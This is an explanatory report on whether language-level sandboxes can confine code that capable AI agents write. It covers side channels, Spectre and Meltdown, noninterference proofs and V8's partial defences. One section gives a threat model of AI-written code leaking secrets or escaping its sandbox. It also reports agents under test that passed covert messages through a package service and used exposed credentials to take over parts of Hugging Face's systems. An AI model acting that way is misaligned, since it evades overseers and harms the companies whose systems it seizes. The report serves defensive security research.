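# Whether language-level sandboxes can contain capable AI systems that use side channels

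## What a language-level sandbox protects and what a side channel is

A language-level sandbox runs untrusted code in the same operating-system process as other programs and keeps them apart through the rules of a programming language, or of the runtime that loads and executes the code. Web browsers made the technique common, since nearly every page carries JavaScript that the reader has never inspected. Cloud companies later used browsers' JavaScript engines to run many customers' programs on one server. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of such servers, now offers these sandboxes for the short programs that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and code) write in the middle of a job. The trade-press article *Cloudflare Says Containers Are Too Slow for AI Agent Sandboxing* reports that a sandbox of this kind starts in a few milliseconds and takes up a few megabytes.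 Its weakness is that the rules control only what a program may read and write, while information can also escape through the time a processor takes to do the work.

### How a runtime confines code

Hardware usually separates programs. The operating system gives each running program a process with its own view of memory, and the processor blocks any access outside that view. There is no such barrier inside a process by default. Corry and Gupta point out in *Safe in the sandbox* that all the threads of a process have traditionally had access to the same memory. To keep two programs apart within one process, a runtime has to rely on software.

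Type safety prevents a program from naming memory it does not own. A JavaScript program, for example, holds references to objects, and no operation in the language turns a number into a reference. With bounds checks, the runtime tests whether 0 ≤ *i* < *n* before the program gets element *i* of an array with *n* elements. The runtime also gives each program its own heap, the region where its objects live, and never passes a reference from one program to another. The security argument is by induction. The program starts with references only into its own heap, and every permitted operation yields either plain data or another reference into that heap, so no sequence of permitted operations can reach another program's data. This argument is sound as long as the runtime has no bugs, but it does not account for how long the operations take.

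V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, separates code using isolates. Its developers define an isolate as "a VM instance with its own heap", and their programming reference forbids using one isolate's objects in another. V8 can also store references inside the heap as 32-bit offsets from a base address, so that even a corrupted reference lands within the same 4 GiB region. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that tens of thousands of customers can share one process on Cloudflare's platform. Cloudflare estimates in its *Security model* that strict process isolation could easily increase processor use tenfold.

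WebAssembly is a portable low-level code format into which compilers can translate C, C++ or Rust. Because C has raw pointers, WebAssembly cannot confine programs the way JavaScript does. Instead, each program, or module, gets a linear memory, a block whose addresses start at zero, and a C pointer becomes an offset into that block. Accessing an offset past the end causes a trap, which stops the program at once. WebAssembly's *Security* states that the call stack is stored where the module cannot overwrite it, and that an indirect function call proceeds only if the function's type matches the one the caller declared. A module also cannot make system calls, which programs normally use to access files or the network. According to the *Security* page for Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, a module can reach the outside world only through interfaces that someone has explicitly linked to it.

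The sandbox isolates the module as a whole but does not separate the objects inside it, so an overflowing buffer in a C program can still overwrite its neighbour in linear memory. Some runtimes use hardware to enforce the module's boundary. By default, Wasmtime omits the explicit bounds check on each memory access and relies on page faults, which the processor raises when an access hits an address with no usable memory behind it. The underlying technique, taught at MIT as software fault isolation, does not require support from the hardware or operating system. However, developers have to compile their code for the sandbox because existing program files will not run in it.

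The developers of these sandboxes acknowledge this gap. WebAssembly's list of remaining dangers includes timing attacks against modules. V8's developers have added the V8 Sandbox, a further barrier inside the process, to limit the damage from bugs in the engine. They assumed that an attacker can already read memory outside the V8 Sandbox, "for example through hardware side channels", and it aims only to prevent writes to that memory.

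### The layers below

Underneath the language sit several other places to draw the boundary. Most of them depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and answers system calls. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, went through the middle of this ladder in a July 2026 talk on sandboxes for agents, which The Stack reported. In order, with what enforces each:

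1. Process: the processor's memory hardware, which the kernel configures, keeps each process out of the others' memory.
2. Container: the host's kernel gives a group of processes a restricted view of files, networks and other processes, caps their use of the machine, and can refuse selected system calls.
3. gVisor: a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, answers the sandboxed code's system calls and makes only a limited set of its own to the host.
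4. MicroVM: the processor's virtualisation features and a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, confine a stripped-down guest that has its own kernel.
5. Separate machine: physical separation does the work, and only the network link remains to police.

gVisor reimplements the Linux interface in the memory-safe language Go and passes no system calls through to the host's kernel, so an attacker has to break both gVisor and that kernel. Its developers rightly reject the common label "system-call filter", because a filter lets approved calls through to the host's kernel.

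Operators can also combine layers. Cloudflare runs its isolates inside a process that has no access to the filesystem or the network, so a bug in V8 does not by itself give an attacker access to the server. The ladder ranks layers by how well they protect against that sort of takeover. It is a poorer guide to timing leaks, because any code on a system, whether "native, sandboxed, or virtualized" (gVisor's *Security Model*), may be able to exploit hardware side channels.

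### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives data to a service, a program written by someone else. Access controls can keep the service out of the customer's other files, but it must read its input. Lampson asked how to stop the service from passing that input to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence.

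Lampson's examples start with obvious channels, such as a file that the service's owner collects later. The service could also encode data in its bill or use file locks. If a system refuses to open a file that another program already has open, one program can send a bit by holding the file open or leaving it closed, and another can read the bit by trying to open the file. Neither program has to write anything. The service could also vary its load on the machine while a second program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all", and distinguished it from storage and from legitimate outputs such as the bill. Later usage also counts hidden storage channels as covert. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as those that carry information by when something happens rather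 than what happens.

Noise does not close such a channel. Lampson observed that a suitable encoding gets the message through however small the effect on the system, provided it is not zero. Information theory makes this exact. If each bit arrives flipped with probability *p*, the channel's capacity is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per use. At *p* = 0.4 the receiver does little better than a coin toss, yet C is still about 0.029, so one reliable bit costs roughly 34 uses. Capacity falls to zero only at *p* = 0.5.

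Lampson proposed letting the customer dictate everything the service puts into a channel, with the operating system enforcing this by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. He conceded that this might be very inefficient, and offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which was to limit the channel's capacity. Steven Lipner was more pessimistic in his 1975 comment on the problem. As lecture slides from Purdue University summarise it, each program would have to see a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, and it is unclear whether this can work when users also have a sense of time outside the system. Slides from Portland State University (2007) quote Lipner as saying that closing the covert channel carries "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Engineers still argue over the same options, and the leakage rate,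 the number of secret bits an attacker recovers per unit of time, is a modern version of Lampson's capacity.

### Caches, side channels and covert channels

On a modern processor, the best-known shared resource of this kind is the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the cores. Accessing data in the cache takes a few nanoseconds less than accessing data that is not there. The cache's contents are part of the microarchitectural state, the internal state of the processor that programs cannot read directly but can infer from timing. *A survey of microarchitectural timing attacks and countermeasures on contemporary hardware* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) describes timing channels as exposing this hidden state.

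Suppose two programs share a cache, and one looks up a table entry whose position depends on a secret. The lookup brings that entry into the cache and may push out some of the other program's data. The second program times accesses to its own data, finds one slow, and learns roughly where the first program's entry lies. Both programs pass every type check and bounds check, and the second reads only its own memory and a clock.

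A program leaks information unintentionally through a side channel, whereas the sender in a covert channel cooperates, though the physical effect may be identical. A careful programmer can protect a cryptographic library from an eavesdropper by rewriting it so that its memory accesses no longer depend on the key. Such rewriting does not help against a sender that leaks deliberately, because that sender can pick the clearest signal and repeat it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) noted that malicious users could exploit some covert channels without planting a cooperating program, which is close to the present idea of a side channel. It also described a covert channel as typically a side effect of software that is functioning properly, so there may be no bug to fix.

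Only some side channels concern software isolation. Others require an instrument near the device to measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Szefer (2018), in *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses*, points out that timing channels inside the processor need no such instrument. This is why they matter to anyone who rents out space on a shared machine. Spectre-class attacks go further by exploiting speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions on a guess and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work can leave traces of data that the program was never allowed to access.

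Operating systems do not yet have a general defense against timing channels. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that they enforce memory protection but have no equivalent for time. Researchers have mathematically proved that seL4, a small kernel, is correct and has no covert storage channels, but according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), no such proof existed for timing channels.

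### The threat model for code that an AI writes

A sandbox for an AI system usually holds the code that the model has written or the commands it has issued, while the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are on other servers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this arrangement for its model Claude. The model and the software loop that drives it stay outside the sandbox, send a command into it and get a string of text back. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separates the model from the sandbox in the same way for tests of dangerous capabilities.

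The attacker is a program written by a capable AI model. The program can do anything the sandbox's language allows, and the model can read the output, revise the code and try again, using its knowledge of the published literature. It cannot attach instruments to the hardware or replace the runtime. The model need not be malicious. A prompt injection (text planted in a web page or document to redirect the model) can make it write hostile code for someone else, and a model may also go too far in pursuit of an ordinary task. UK AISI described accidental damage as its main concern in 2025, while it was also researching defences against misaligned models that attack their sandboxes. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* tells companies that run only code under their own control that they are probably unaffected by speculative attacks, but warns those that generate and run code not fully under their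 control, a description that fits an AI agent.

The data such code could read depends on what is nearby, which might be other customers' data, or passwords and access keys in the same process. At one bit per second, leaking a 128-bit key takes a little over two minutes, while leaking a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters (1.6 trillion bits) takes about 50,000 years. A slow side channel could therefore leak keys long before it could leak a model's weights, even if the weights were within reach.

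### Reading, sending and taking control

People use "escape" for several failures that need different defences. One is reading secrets, which code can do directly through a side channel. Another is sending messages, either to the outside world or to another instance of the model in a separate sandbox. If the sandbox has a network connection or returns text to the model, the code has little need for a covert channel to send messages; Lampson would have called the returned text a legitimate channel. Covert channels matter once the operator has removed those routes, or when two instances that should work independently share a machine.

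A side channel alone does not give an attacker control of the host, because timing a memory access changes nothing in another program. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* reserves the word escape for running arbitrary code on the host machine. But a side channel can reveal information the attacker needs, such as an access token. Anthropic's engineers worried about these tokens because whoever holds one can start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. They chose to keep the tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them, because narrowing a token's permissions means guessing what a model cannot do with it. A leak can also undo a defence. V8's developers doubt the value of memory tagging, a hardware feature that checks a hidden label on each memory access, partly because side channels available from JavaScript could reveal the labels. An attacker who knew the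 labels could get past this check but would still need a memory-corruption bug to exploit.

According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, agents under test exchanged messages through an ordinary internal service for software packages, then used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities to take over parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In Lampson's scheme, the package service was a storage channel when used to pass messages, and he thought an operating system could block such channels fairly easily once someone had noticed them.

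## How speculative execution gets past a software check

The security argument for a language-level sandbox covers the operations a program performs, but not those the processor runs speculatively on a wrong guess and then discards. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this discarded work can leak a secret even when the software check protecting it is correct.

### From a wrong guess to a leak

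Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, the processor's basic unit of time. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor guesses instead of waiting. It saves a checkpoint of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues along the more likely path. When the value arrives, the processor keeps the work if the guess was right. Otherwise, it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path. A wrong guess takes about as much time as waiting would have. It also leaves the program's registers and memory correct, so engineers had assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security.

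Suppose that a sandboxed program asks for element 1,000 of an array that has 100 elements. The runtime's bounds check ought to refuse, and it will. A leak can happen anyway:

1. The processor reaches the check before the array's length has arrived from memory, and guesses that the request is in bounds.
2. Acting on the guess, it fetches whatever lies where element 1,000 would be, which might be part of another customer's password.
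3. It then reads a second memory location, whose address depends on the value it has just fetched. This read brings the second location into the cache.
4. The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor restores its registers. By the rules of the language, the program never received the value.
5. The second location is still in the cache, so reading it takes less time than reading its neighbours. That difference in time reveals the value.

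Researchers call the discarded steps transient instructions. Kocher, Horn and colleagues report in the later, abridged version of *Spectre Attacks* that speculation can run hundreds of instructions ahead.

This flaw is awkward for software developers because the program contains no mistake to correct. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' public website on the attacks, warns that the safety checks in well-written programs may even make them more susceptible. Each check adds another result for the processor to guess. The bounds check is the standard example, but a wrong guess can also get past a check on an object's type, so type safety fails in the same way.

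The attack can also work without the cache. Kocher and colleagues concluded that almost any observable effect of the transient instructions could leak information, such as how long they keep the processor's multiplier busy. In *SoK*, a survey of software defences, Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021) point out that the path code takes after reading a secret can also leak it.

Spectre lets an attacker read secret memory but not change it, because the processor discards anything the transient instructions write. It also exposes only memory that the victim's process could ordinarily read. This second limit offers little protection in a language-level sandbox, where attacker and victim share a process. Kocher and colleagues, for example, wrote a JavaScript program that read private data from the browser process running it.

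Language-level sandboxes also help an attacker by letting them supply the code that the attack needs. Against an ordinary program, the attacker has to find a suitable sequence of instructions already in the program. Horn (2018), a researcher in Google's Project Zero security team, found no exploitable sequence of the bounds-check kind in existing software. Horn instead attacked the Linux kernel through eBPF, a language-level sandbox that lets ordinary users run small programs inside the kernel under the supervision of a software checker. Google (2018) concluded more generally that it is hard to run untrusted code inside a process and restrict which of the process's memory that code can access.

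### What the processor guesses

Researchers sort the variants of Spectre by what the processor guesses. The leak described above depends on a guess about the outcome of a branch, a point where the program takes one of two paths. Horn called this leak "bounds check bypass", and it is also known as variant 1.

Variant 2, branch target injection, exploits the processor's predictions of where a jump leads. Programs often compute a jump's destination as they run, for example when the function to call depends on an object's type. If the destination is slow to arrive, the processor predicts it from a table of earlier jumps. A wrong prediction can send the processor to unrelated code. Programs that take turns on the same processor core share this table, so one process can influence the predictions made for another, or for the kernel. Google described the variant as difficult to use but potentially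 very powerful, because it crosses arbitrary boundaries. Horn used it from inside a virtual machine to read the memory of the host's kernel. Kernels and hypervisors therefore needed defenses against Spectre as well, although the attacker has less control there than in a shared process.

A processor also predicts whether a later read depends on an earlier write. If the write's address is not yet known, the processor may predict that the two use different locations and let the read go first. When that prediction is wrong, the read returns the old value. Transient instructions could then use a secret that the program had already overwritten, or an unsafe reference that it had replaced with a safe one. Microsoft's *Analysis and mitigation of speculative store bypass (CVE-2018-3639)* (2018) describes this variant, often called variant 4, which Ken Johnson of Microsoft and Horn discovered independently.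 Microsoft rated the risk to its customers as low because it knew of no exploitable instruction sequence in its own software. It made a partial exception for JavaScript engines, since they might compile an attacker's code into such a sequence.

The list of known kinds of speculation keeps growing. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, added a separate class for function return addresses and found ways to influence predictions that earlier work had overlooked. By the time of Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, the list included guesses about the address an instruction will read and the value it will find there.

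### Meltdown and the kernel's boundary

Meltdown was disclosed at the same time as Spectre and also recovers data through the cache, but it breaks a different barrier, the one between ordinary programs and the kernel's memory. Operating systems used to keep that memory mapped into every process, which made system calls fast, and relied on the processor to stop ordinary programs from reading it. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the mapping covered all of the machine's physical memory. A program that tried to read it would cause a fault, an error that transfers control to the kernel.

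*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that an ordinary program could read kernel memory on vulnerable processors at up to 503 kilobytes per second. These processors execute instructions out of order, as soon as the necessary data is ready. When a program tried to read forbidden memory, the processor passed the value to later instructions before acting on the fault. Those instructions left a trace in the cache, from which the program could recover the value. The exposed memory could include data from other processes and from containers that shared the same kernel.

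According to Canella and colleagues, Meltdown bypasses rules that the hardware is supposed to enforce, while Spectre bypasses rules that software defines, such as bounds checks. Spectre does this by making the processor work on data that the victim may read but the attacker may not. A chip designer can stop Meltdown by having the processor pass on a dummy value after a faulting read. No similar fix is available for a bounds check, because the processor executes it as a comparison followed by an ordinary read and has no record of which parts of a process's memory belong to which sandboxed program.

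Meltdown was also easier to fix in software than Spectre. Lipp and colleagues showed that KAISER, an existing defence that hides most of the kernel's memory from running programs, largely prevented the attack. The major operating systems adopted versions of it, but KAISER does not stop Spectre. Canella and colleagues found another Meltdown-type attack, in which transient instructions on Intel processors bypass memory protection keys, a hardware feature that divides one process's memory into domains with separately switched access rights. This matters for any attempt to strengthen a language-level sandbox with such keys.

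### Disclosure and the processors affected

Horn's team reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Kocher, Lipp and their collaborators also reported it before the findings became public in January 2018. Kocher, Horn and colleagues say that keeping the results secret until then was unusually complicated because so many companies and products were involved.

The researchers found Spectre in every processor they tested that used speculative execution, including designs from Intel, AMD and Arm, in machines from servers to phones. A year later, *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) added MIPS, IBM and Oracle to the list of vendors that had reported affected products.

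Meltdown affected a narrower range of processors. In 2018 its discoverers warned that it potentially affected almost every Intel processor since 1995, though they had tested it only on generations released from 2011 onwards. The abridged *Spectre Attacks* describes the vulnerability as specific to many Intel and a few Arm processors. Canella and colleagues found a related leak on AMD processors through an instruction that checks array bounds in hardware.

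The discoverers did not know whether anyone had already used either attack, and they warned that using them would leave no trace in traditional log files.

### Noninterference

Memory safety restricts which locations a program may access. To describe what went wrong with Spectre, researchers needed a definition of security based on what an attacker can learn. They used noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) explains that one party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs the other later sees. Rushby preferred this to definitions based on access control, which describe a mechanism and so give no guidance when that mechanism proves inadequate. Bounds checks and type checks are also mechanisms, so a definition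 of security based on them would have the same problem.

For programs, the usual version compares two runs. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two starting states that agree on all public data but may contain different secrets, and let T(σ) be everything the attacker observes when the program starts from σ. The program satisfies noninterference if

T(σ₁) = T(σ₂) for every such pair.

Two runs that differ only in the secret must therefore look the same to the attacker. The definition does not specify T, and Cauligi and colleagues divide that task between two models. The execution model specifies which steps the machine takes, including any it takes speculatively. The leakage model specifies which effects of those steps the attacker can observe.

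Consider a program that tries to read a fifth cell from a four-cell array. The fifth cell belongs to someone else and holds a secret bit *s*. If the read succeeded, the program would then read one of two public cells, L if *s* is 0 and R if *s* is 1. The check blocks the first read, so the program always returns "refused". The table compares the runs with *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 under each combination of models, assuming that the processor guesses wrongly whenever the model lets it guess.

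| Does the machine guess? | What the attacker observes | Run with *s* = 0 | Run with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The result | refused | refused |
| No | The result and the cells read | refused; none | refused; none |
| Yes | The result | refused | refused |
| Yes | The result and the cells read | refused; fifth cell, then L | refused; fifth cell, then R |

The top row shows the language's own semantics, under which the program satisfies noninterference. The cells read represent the state of the cache, since reading a cell leaves a copy there. In this program, neither speculation nor a visible cache breaks noninterference alone, but with both, the two runs differ and the attacker learns *s*.

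Rewriting code so that its timing does not depend on secrets, the usual defense in cryptography, does not help here. Cauligi and colleagues note that a program can handle only public data and still leak secrets from elsewhere in memory once the processor speculatively runs past a check.

### What a security proof has to include

*SPECTECTOR* (2018) turned this comparison into a test for the damage that speculation adds. Write N(σ) for the attacker's observations on a machine that does not guess, and S(σ) for those on a machine that does. A program satisfies speculative noninterference if, for every pair of states that agree on public data,

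N(σ₁) = N(σ₂) implies S(σ₁) = S(σ₂).

The test requires that if an attacker cannot tell two runs of a program apart without speculation, speculation must not make them distinguishable. The example fails because the attacker observes a difference between the two runs only when the processor speculates. A program that already leaks its secret in normal operation can pass, since the test only checks for leaks that speculation adds.

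Proofs of memory safety normally assume a processor without speculative execution. On such a processor, no program can leak anything extra through speculation, so every program passes a test for such leaks. *Exorcising Spectres with Secure Compilers* (2019) makes this point about its own source languages, which have no speculative execution and therefore trivially satisfy a version of this property. A developer could rigorously prove that a sandbox never reads outside its bounds and still have no evidence about whether it leaks through Spectre. The proof would remain correct for its model, and it would still be evidence against bugs that let an attacker overwrite memory. Proving confidentiality on a real processor requires a model that includes speculation.

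For cryptographic code, researchers usually use a leakage model in which the attacker sees the addresses a program accesses and the path it takes. Cauligi and colleagues recommend a stronger model for sandboxes, in which the attacker sees every value the program loads. This makes sense when the attacker wrote the program and can choose how to reveal those values. Under the stronger model, the secret in the example counts as lost as soon as the processor reads the fifth cell, whether or not it goes on to L or R. To meet this standard, a sandbox has to keep untrusted code from reading forbidden data even when the processor guesses wrong.

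Fabian and colleagues show that such proofs are possible, at least for small programs. Their tool, also called Spectector, supports a subset of the instructions for Intel and AMD's x86 processors. It either finds a leak or proves that there is none under a chosen model of speculation. Chip makers often do not document how their processors predict, so the tool models the worst case, a processor that always guesses wrong. A program with no leaks in this case also has none under a large class of real prediction strategies.

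Fabian and colleagues model five kinds of processor guess, covering branches, jumps, writes, function returns and cases where the processor continues straight past an instruction that should have diverted it. They also model 18 combinations of these, because one of their example programs leaks only if the processor guesses wrongly about both a branch and an earlier write. An analysis of either guess alone would miss the leak.

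A proof of this kind therefore covers only the guesses on its list, and nobody outside the chip makers can be sure that the list is complete. Kocher and colleagues argued in 2018 that processor specifications would have to state what information a chip may expose, and that until then no one could know whether a piece of code was safe on all current processors. Eight years later, Fabian and colleagues found that researchers still lacked a precise understanding of speculation in current processors, while new generations of chips were adding more of it.

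## Why repairs inside the runtime fell short

A Spectre-class attack must read data speculatively and then time the trace that the read leaves. V8's *A year with Spectre* (2019) noted that stopping either step would be enough in theory, but the engine's developers knew of no perfect way to stop either. In 2018 they and other browser makers shipped partial repairs for both.

### Coarser clocks and no shared memory

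The easiest repair was to make clocks less precise. Reading a value from the fastest cache may take only three nanoseconds less than reading it from the next cache down, and a clock that ticks once per microsecond is too coarse to measure that difference. V8's developers also suggest adding random jitter to the clock. This does not slow legitimate programs down, but they can no longer time themselves precisely.

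Browsers also had to deal with shared memory, because a thread can use it as a clock by reading a count that another thread keeps there. Chrome 63 disabled SharedArrayBuffer, the JavaScript feature that lets threads share memory, according to Chromium, Chrome's open-source project. Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on V8 at Google, found that such a clock could distinguish individual cache hits from misses. Disabling the feature also took away a fast way for threads to exchange data.

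Neither repair removes the difference in time. If one operation takes δ longer than another and the clock ticks every τ, a program can repeat the operation until the differences add up to a full tick, which takes about

n = τ/δ

repetitions. With δ = 3 nanoseconds and τ = 1,000 nanoseconds, *n* is about 334. Noise raises the number, but a computer can do hundreds of repetitions very quickly.

Röttger and Janc, security engineers at Google, showed in 2021 that coarser clocks gave little protection. One of their JavaScript programs leaked 60 bytes per second from a browser's memory using clocks with a precision of one millisecond or worse. At that rate, leaking a 128-bit key takes about a quarter of a second. Another program leaked 8 kilobytes per second with a 5-microsecond clock, though less stably. Coarse clocks can therefore slow an attacker considerably without preventing the theft of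 a password.

### Why timing leaks follow from optimisation

Mcilroy and colleagues argue that adjusting clocks cannot solve the problem, because the leak comes from what makes processors fast. In their model, the architectural state σ is what a program can read, such as its registers and memory. The microarchitectural state μ also includes hidden details such as the contents of the cache. A function R removes those details, so R(μ) = σ.

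Many hidden states correspond to the same visible state, and optimisations make use of this. Suppose that a value is in the cache in state μ₁ but not in μ₂. Then

R(μ₁) = R(μ₂), but time(μ₁) < time(μ₂).

A program computes the same answer from either hidden state but finishes sooner from μ₁. An observer who times the program can tell which state the machine was in, and that state depends on what ran earlier.

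An attacker must also be able to repeat the effect until a coarse clock registers it. An optimisation that stopped working after saving a total of K seconds would save only a fraction K/T of a run of T seconds, and that fraction shrinks towards zero as programs run longer. Chip designers therefore want optimisations that go on saving time, and an attacker can accumulate those savings until any clock shows them. Making the program wait afterwards could hide the savings, but if the clock has to stay close to real time, the wait must cancel nearly all the benefit of the optimisation.

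According to Mcilroy and colleagues, this argument covers nearly all optimisations. It requires a clock that keeps a roughly steady rate, and it shows only that hidden state is observable. A secret that a program is merely storing enters that state through speculation, so the remaining repairs try to control what the processor does after a wrong guess.

### Barriers and masks

The most direct approach is a speculation barrier, an instruction that keeps the processor from executing later code on a guess. V8's developers put the instruction Intel recommends for this at every branch. The Octane JavaScript benchmarks then ran 2.8 times slower, with some tests up to five times slower. Intel originally designed the instruction to order memory reads, and outsiders cannot inspect what else it holds back. A barrier also works only if the processor reaches it, and under variant 2 the processor can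 mispredict a jump's destination and land beyond the barrier.

Masking slows programs much less. It slowed V8 by 10% on Octane. When a program reads element *i* of an array of length *n*, the compiler adds code that sets *m* to 1 if *i* < *n* and to 0 otherwise, and then reads element *i* × *m*. This leaves valid reads unchanged and turns invalid ones into reads of element 0, even if the processor wrongly predicts that the bounds check will pass, because the processor calculates *m* instead of predicting it.

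Masking array indexes does not protect a program's other checks. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) notes that defences deployed in compilers and kernels target bounds checks, although a wrong guess at any branch can break a program's rules. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) found that a program can also speculatively write past the end of an array. The processor eventually discards the write, but the write can first change what later transient instructions do and so get around some of the defences against variant 1.

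V8's developers therefore extended masking to every check that the compiler inserts. The program keeps a flag that starts at 1 and becomes 0 when execution follows the wrong side of a branch. The compiler adds code that multiplies the address of every later read by this flag. The overhead rose to 19%.

Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof that the flag works. Until the processor mispredicts, it reads only locations the program would read anyway. Afterwards the flag is 0, so every read goes to address 0. If address 0 holds no secret, speculation exposes nothing new. The proof assumes that the processor predicts only branches, and that every path it can take contains the instructions that update the flag. A mispredicted jump can violate the second assumption by landing in code without those instructions.

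V8's developers tried replacing these indirect jumps with retpolines, instruction sequences that keep the processor from using its stored jump predictions. They report that retpolines work only on Intel processors. The table gives the slowdowns that Mcilroy and colleagues measured for these and two narrower repairs.

| Repair in V8 | What it protects | Slowdown | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
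| Barrier at every branch | Checks that use branches | 2.8× on Octane | Mispredicted jumps, variant 4 |
| Retpolines | Indirect jumps | 1.52× on Octane | Wrong guesses at branches, variant 4 |
| Masked array indexes | Array bounds checks | 10% on Octane | Type checks and other checks |
| Flag applied to every read | All checks that use branches | 19% on Octane | Jumps into code without the flag, variant 4 |
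| Masked WebAssembly addresses | Reads from linear memory | 10–20% on WebAssembly | Reads outside linear memory that use other instructions |
| Clearing unused heap memory | Old values in the heap | 1–4% | Old values elsewhere, such as on the stack |

Chrome shipped some of these repairs in versions 64 to 67. According to V8's documentation, its masks slow heavy computation by up to 15% and have almost no effect on the speed of ordinary web applications. The V8 team turned them off by default on platforms where it expected companies to use process isolation. A company that ran several customers' code in one process on such a platform would have had to turn them on itself.

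The masks were also easy to remove by mistake. They don't affect the result of a correct run, so an optimising compiler can treat them as redundant. One of V8's own engineers added an optimisation that accidentally removed some of them.

### The variant that V8 could not repair

All these masks rely on the assumption that a program reads back what it has written. Variant 4 undermines that assumption because a read can overtake an earlier write and get the old value.

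V8's developers cleared unused heap memory so that an early read there would find only zeros. That did not help with the stack, where a function keeps its temporary values. Compiled code reuses places on the stack for values of different types, so the processor might treat an old number as a reference to an object. An attacker who controlled the number could then choose which memory the processor reads. Preventing this on the stack alone would have meant redesigning the part of V8's compiler that generates machine code. The developers estimated that this might take years and still be incomplete. They would also have had to audit the rest of the engine and protect its C++ code with defences that nobody had yet designed.

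Their variant 4 attack could leak 2.5 kilobytes per second, but its reliability started at 0.01% and reached only 20% after improvements. Their variant 1 attack in C++ leaked more than 1 kilobyte per second with 99.99% accuracy. Variant 4 was therefore harder to use, though no easier to rule out. As a remedy, Intel and AMD added a setting, off by default, that disables the kind of guess variant 4 exploits, and Arm added new barriers.

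McIlroy and colleagues concluded that in most programming languages with a clock, an attacker could write a procedure that obeys the language's type rules but can still read any bit of the process's memory. They called this a universal read gadget and built examples in JavaScript and WebAssembly. They wrote that speculative execution defeated "all language-enforced confidentiality" on the hardware of the time, and they knew of no comprehensive software fix. Chrome came to rely mainly on Site Isolation, which runs different web sites in separate processes.

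This conclusion deserves weight because the same people built both the attacks and the defences for a widely used engine. But it doesn't prove that software defences are impossible. The argument about optimisation shows that timing channels will persist, but not that a compiler must let secrets reach them. The decision also rested partly on the engineering effort that went into Spectre, which *A year with Spectre* describes as disproportionate to the threat. A team with a simpler language, or with more to lose from an attack, could reasonably have continued working on software defences.

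### How far the repairs spread

Even an effective repair has to be added to each compiler and runtime separately. *Systematic Analysis of Programming Languages and Their Execution Environments for Spectre Attacks* (Naseredini, Gast and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 compilers, interpreters and other runtimes for 30 popular languages. The researchers read the documentation and wrote to developers. Only 16 of the 42 had a defence against at least one variant of Spectre. For many of the other 26, the researchers found no documented defence and got no answer from the developers.

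The survey found defences most often in compilers that produce machine code directly (12 of 15). Only 4 of the 18 runtimes that first translate a program into an intermediate form had documented defences: V8, Firefox's SpiderMonkey, Microsoft's Chakra and Oracle's GraalVM. The survey confirmed none in the nine interpreters.

The researchers then planted leaky code in a program for each environment and used a separate tool to check whether the secret leaked. It did in 27 of the 42 environments, including 14 of the 18 runtimes with an intermediate form but only one interpreter. The other interpreters may have been too slow for the attack to finish before the processor corrected its misprediction. The tool set up memory that it shared with the target program, so the test showed that a runtime could produce leaky code, but not that an attacker without that shared memory could exploit it. For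 several compilers, turning on the available defences and following best practice would have prevented or reduced the leak.

Some developers had not considered Spectre, or thought an attack on their runtime impossible. The developers of CPython and PyPy, two implementations of Python, thought it impossible. The test attack failed on both, though Naseredini and colleagues warn that a failed attack does not establish safety. Groovy's developers had been unaware of the problem, and the attack worked there. Clojure's designers thought the underlying Java virtual machine should handle it. Java's developers said they could not do so unless programmers indicated where to avoid speculation, but programmers working in such a language had no way to do this.

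### Compilers that expect wrong guesses

V8 is a large engine for a complicated language, and its developers were adding defences to a design that predated Spectre. *Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) started from WebAssembly, which is much simpler, and changed the compiler on the assumption that the processor's predictions would be wrong.

They also argued against relying on separate processes, because an attacker can still train the processor's shared predictors so that a victim leaks its own secret. Using separate processes also gives up the fast startup and high density that attract cloud companies to WebAssembly. Disselkoen and colleagues demonstrated these predictor-training attacks on an existing WebAssembly compiler, as well as attacks in which a malicious program read outside its own sandbox.

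Swivel divides a program into linear blocks. A jump can occur only at the end of a block and must lead to the start of another. Within each block, the compiler masks every memory access so that it stays inside the sandbox's memory. The masks do not depend on checks in earlier blocks, so the processor cannot read outside the sandbox even if it enters the wrong block.

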